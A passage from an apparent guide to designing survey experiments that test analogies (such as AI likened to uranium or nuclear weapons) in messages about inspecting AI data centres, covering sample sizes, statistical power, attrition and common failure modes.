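When opinion is evenly divided and the difference to detect is 5 percentage points, *p* is 0.5 and *d* is 0.05. Each arm then needs 0.5 × 2.80² ÷ 0.0025, or about 1,570 people.

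That is enough for one test, but with five the chance of at least one false alarm could be as high as 25%. The simplest correction is to divide the 5% among the tests, which leaves 1% for each and raises *a* to 2.58. The calculation becomes 0.5 × 3.42² ÷ 0.0025, or about 2,340 people per arm and 14,000 in total. At the $2.50 per person that FrameWorks paid in its pilot, participants alone would cost about $35,000.

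The table shows the smallest difference, in percentage points, that a test would have an 80% chance of detecting.

| People per arm | One test | Five tests sharing the 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 44 | 54 |
| 100 | 20 | 24 |
| 400 | 10 | 12 |
| 1,570 | 5 | 6 |
| 2,340 | 4 | 5 |

A pilot with 20 people per arm is therefore useful mainly for its open-ended answers. Researchers also have to recruit extra people because some won't return for the follow-up. If three in ten don't come back, researchers have to start with about 3,340 per arm to finish with 2,340.

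An organisation that can't afford this should test fewer passages. Testing one comparison against one literal version takes about 3,140 people in total. Asking for opinions both before and after the message can reduce the number further. If people's earlier and later answers correlate at 0.7, adjusting for the earlier ones cuts the required sample by about half (1 − 0.7² = 0.51). But people who have just stated an opinion may stick to it to seem consistent.

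The plan should also specify the smallest gain that would justify keeping the comparison, since failing to find a difference doesn't prove that two passages work equally well. With 2,340 people per arm, if the observed difference is zero, the true difference is probably within 3 points either way. A writer who had decided that only a gain of 5 points was worth the risk of false inferences should then drop the comparison.

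### Three failures and what to do about them

A comparison can win agreement without improving understanding. Support for inspections rises, but people do no better on the factual questions, or they justify their answer by repeating that AI is like uranium. Usually the passage hasn't explained how the two sides correspond. This is common even in teaching. Griffin and colleagues cite a review of introductory geology materials in which 81% of 874 analogies came without such an explanation. The writer should add the explanation and test again. If scores are lower with the comparison than without it, the literal version is better, even if it wins less support.

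If people say they are more worried but are no more willing to back inspections, a more frightening comparison is unlikely to help. In O'Keefe and Hoeken's review, making a threat seem more severe had an average correlation with persuasion of 0.12, compared with 0.20 for showing that the proposed action works. The writer could replace a sentence about the danger with one about what inspectors have found in the past. Open-ended answers may also show that people understood the proposal and disagreed with it, perhaps because they expect China to cheat. In that case the writer needs a better argument or policy.

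*Argument about the source instead of AI.* Respondents use the open answers to argue about whether inspections stopped North Korea, or whether America should have bombed Hiroshima. Coders can count the answers that discuss only the source. If there are many in the nuclear arm and few in the chemical arm, the writer should switch to the chemical comparison. If there are many in both, the literal passage is safer. A speaker who runs into this in conversation shouldn't defend the comparison, because it is quicker to drop it and ask, "Leaving the bomb aside, should anyone check what is going on in the largest data centres?"
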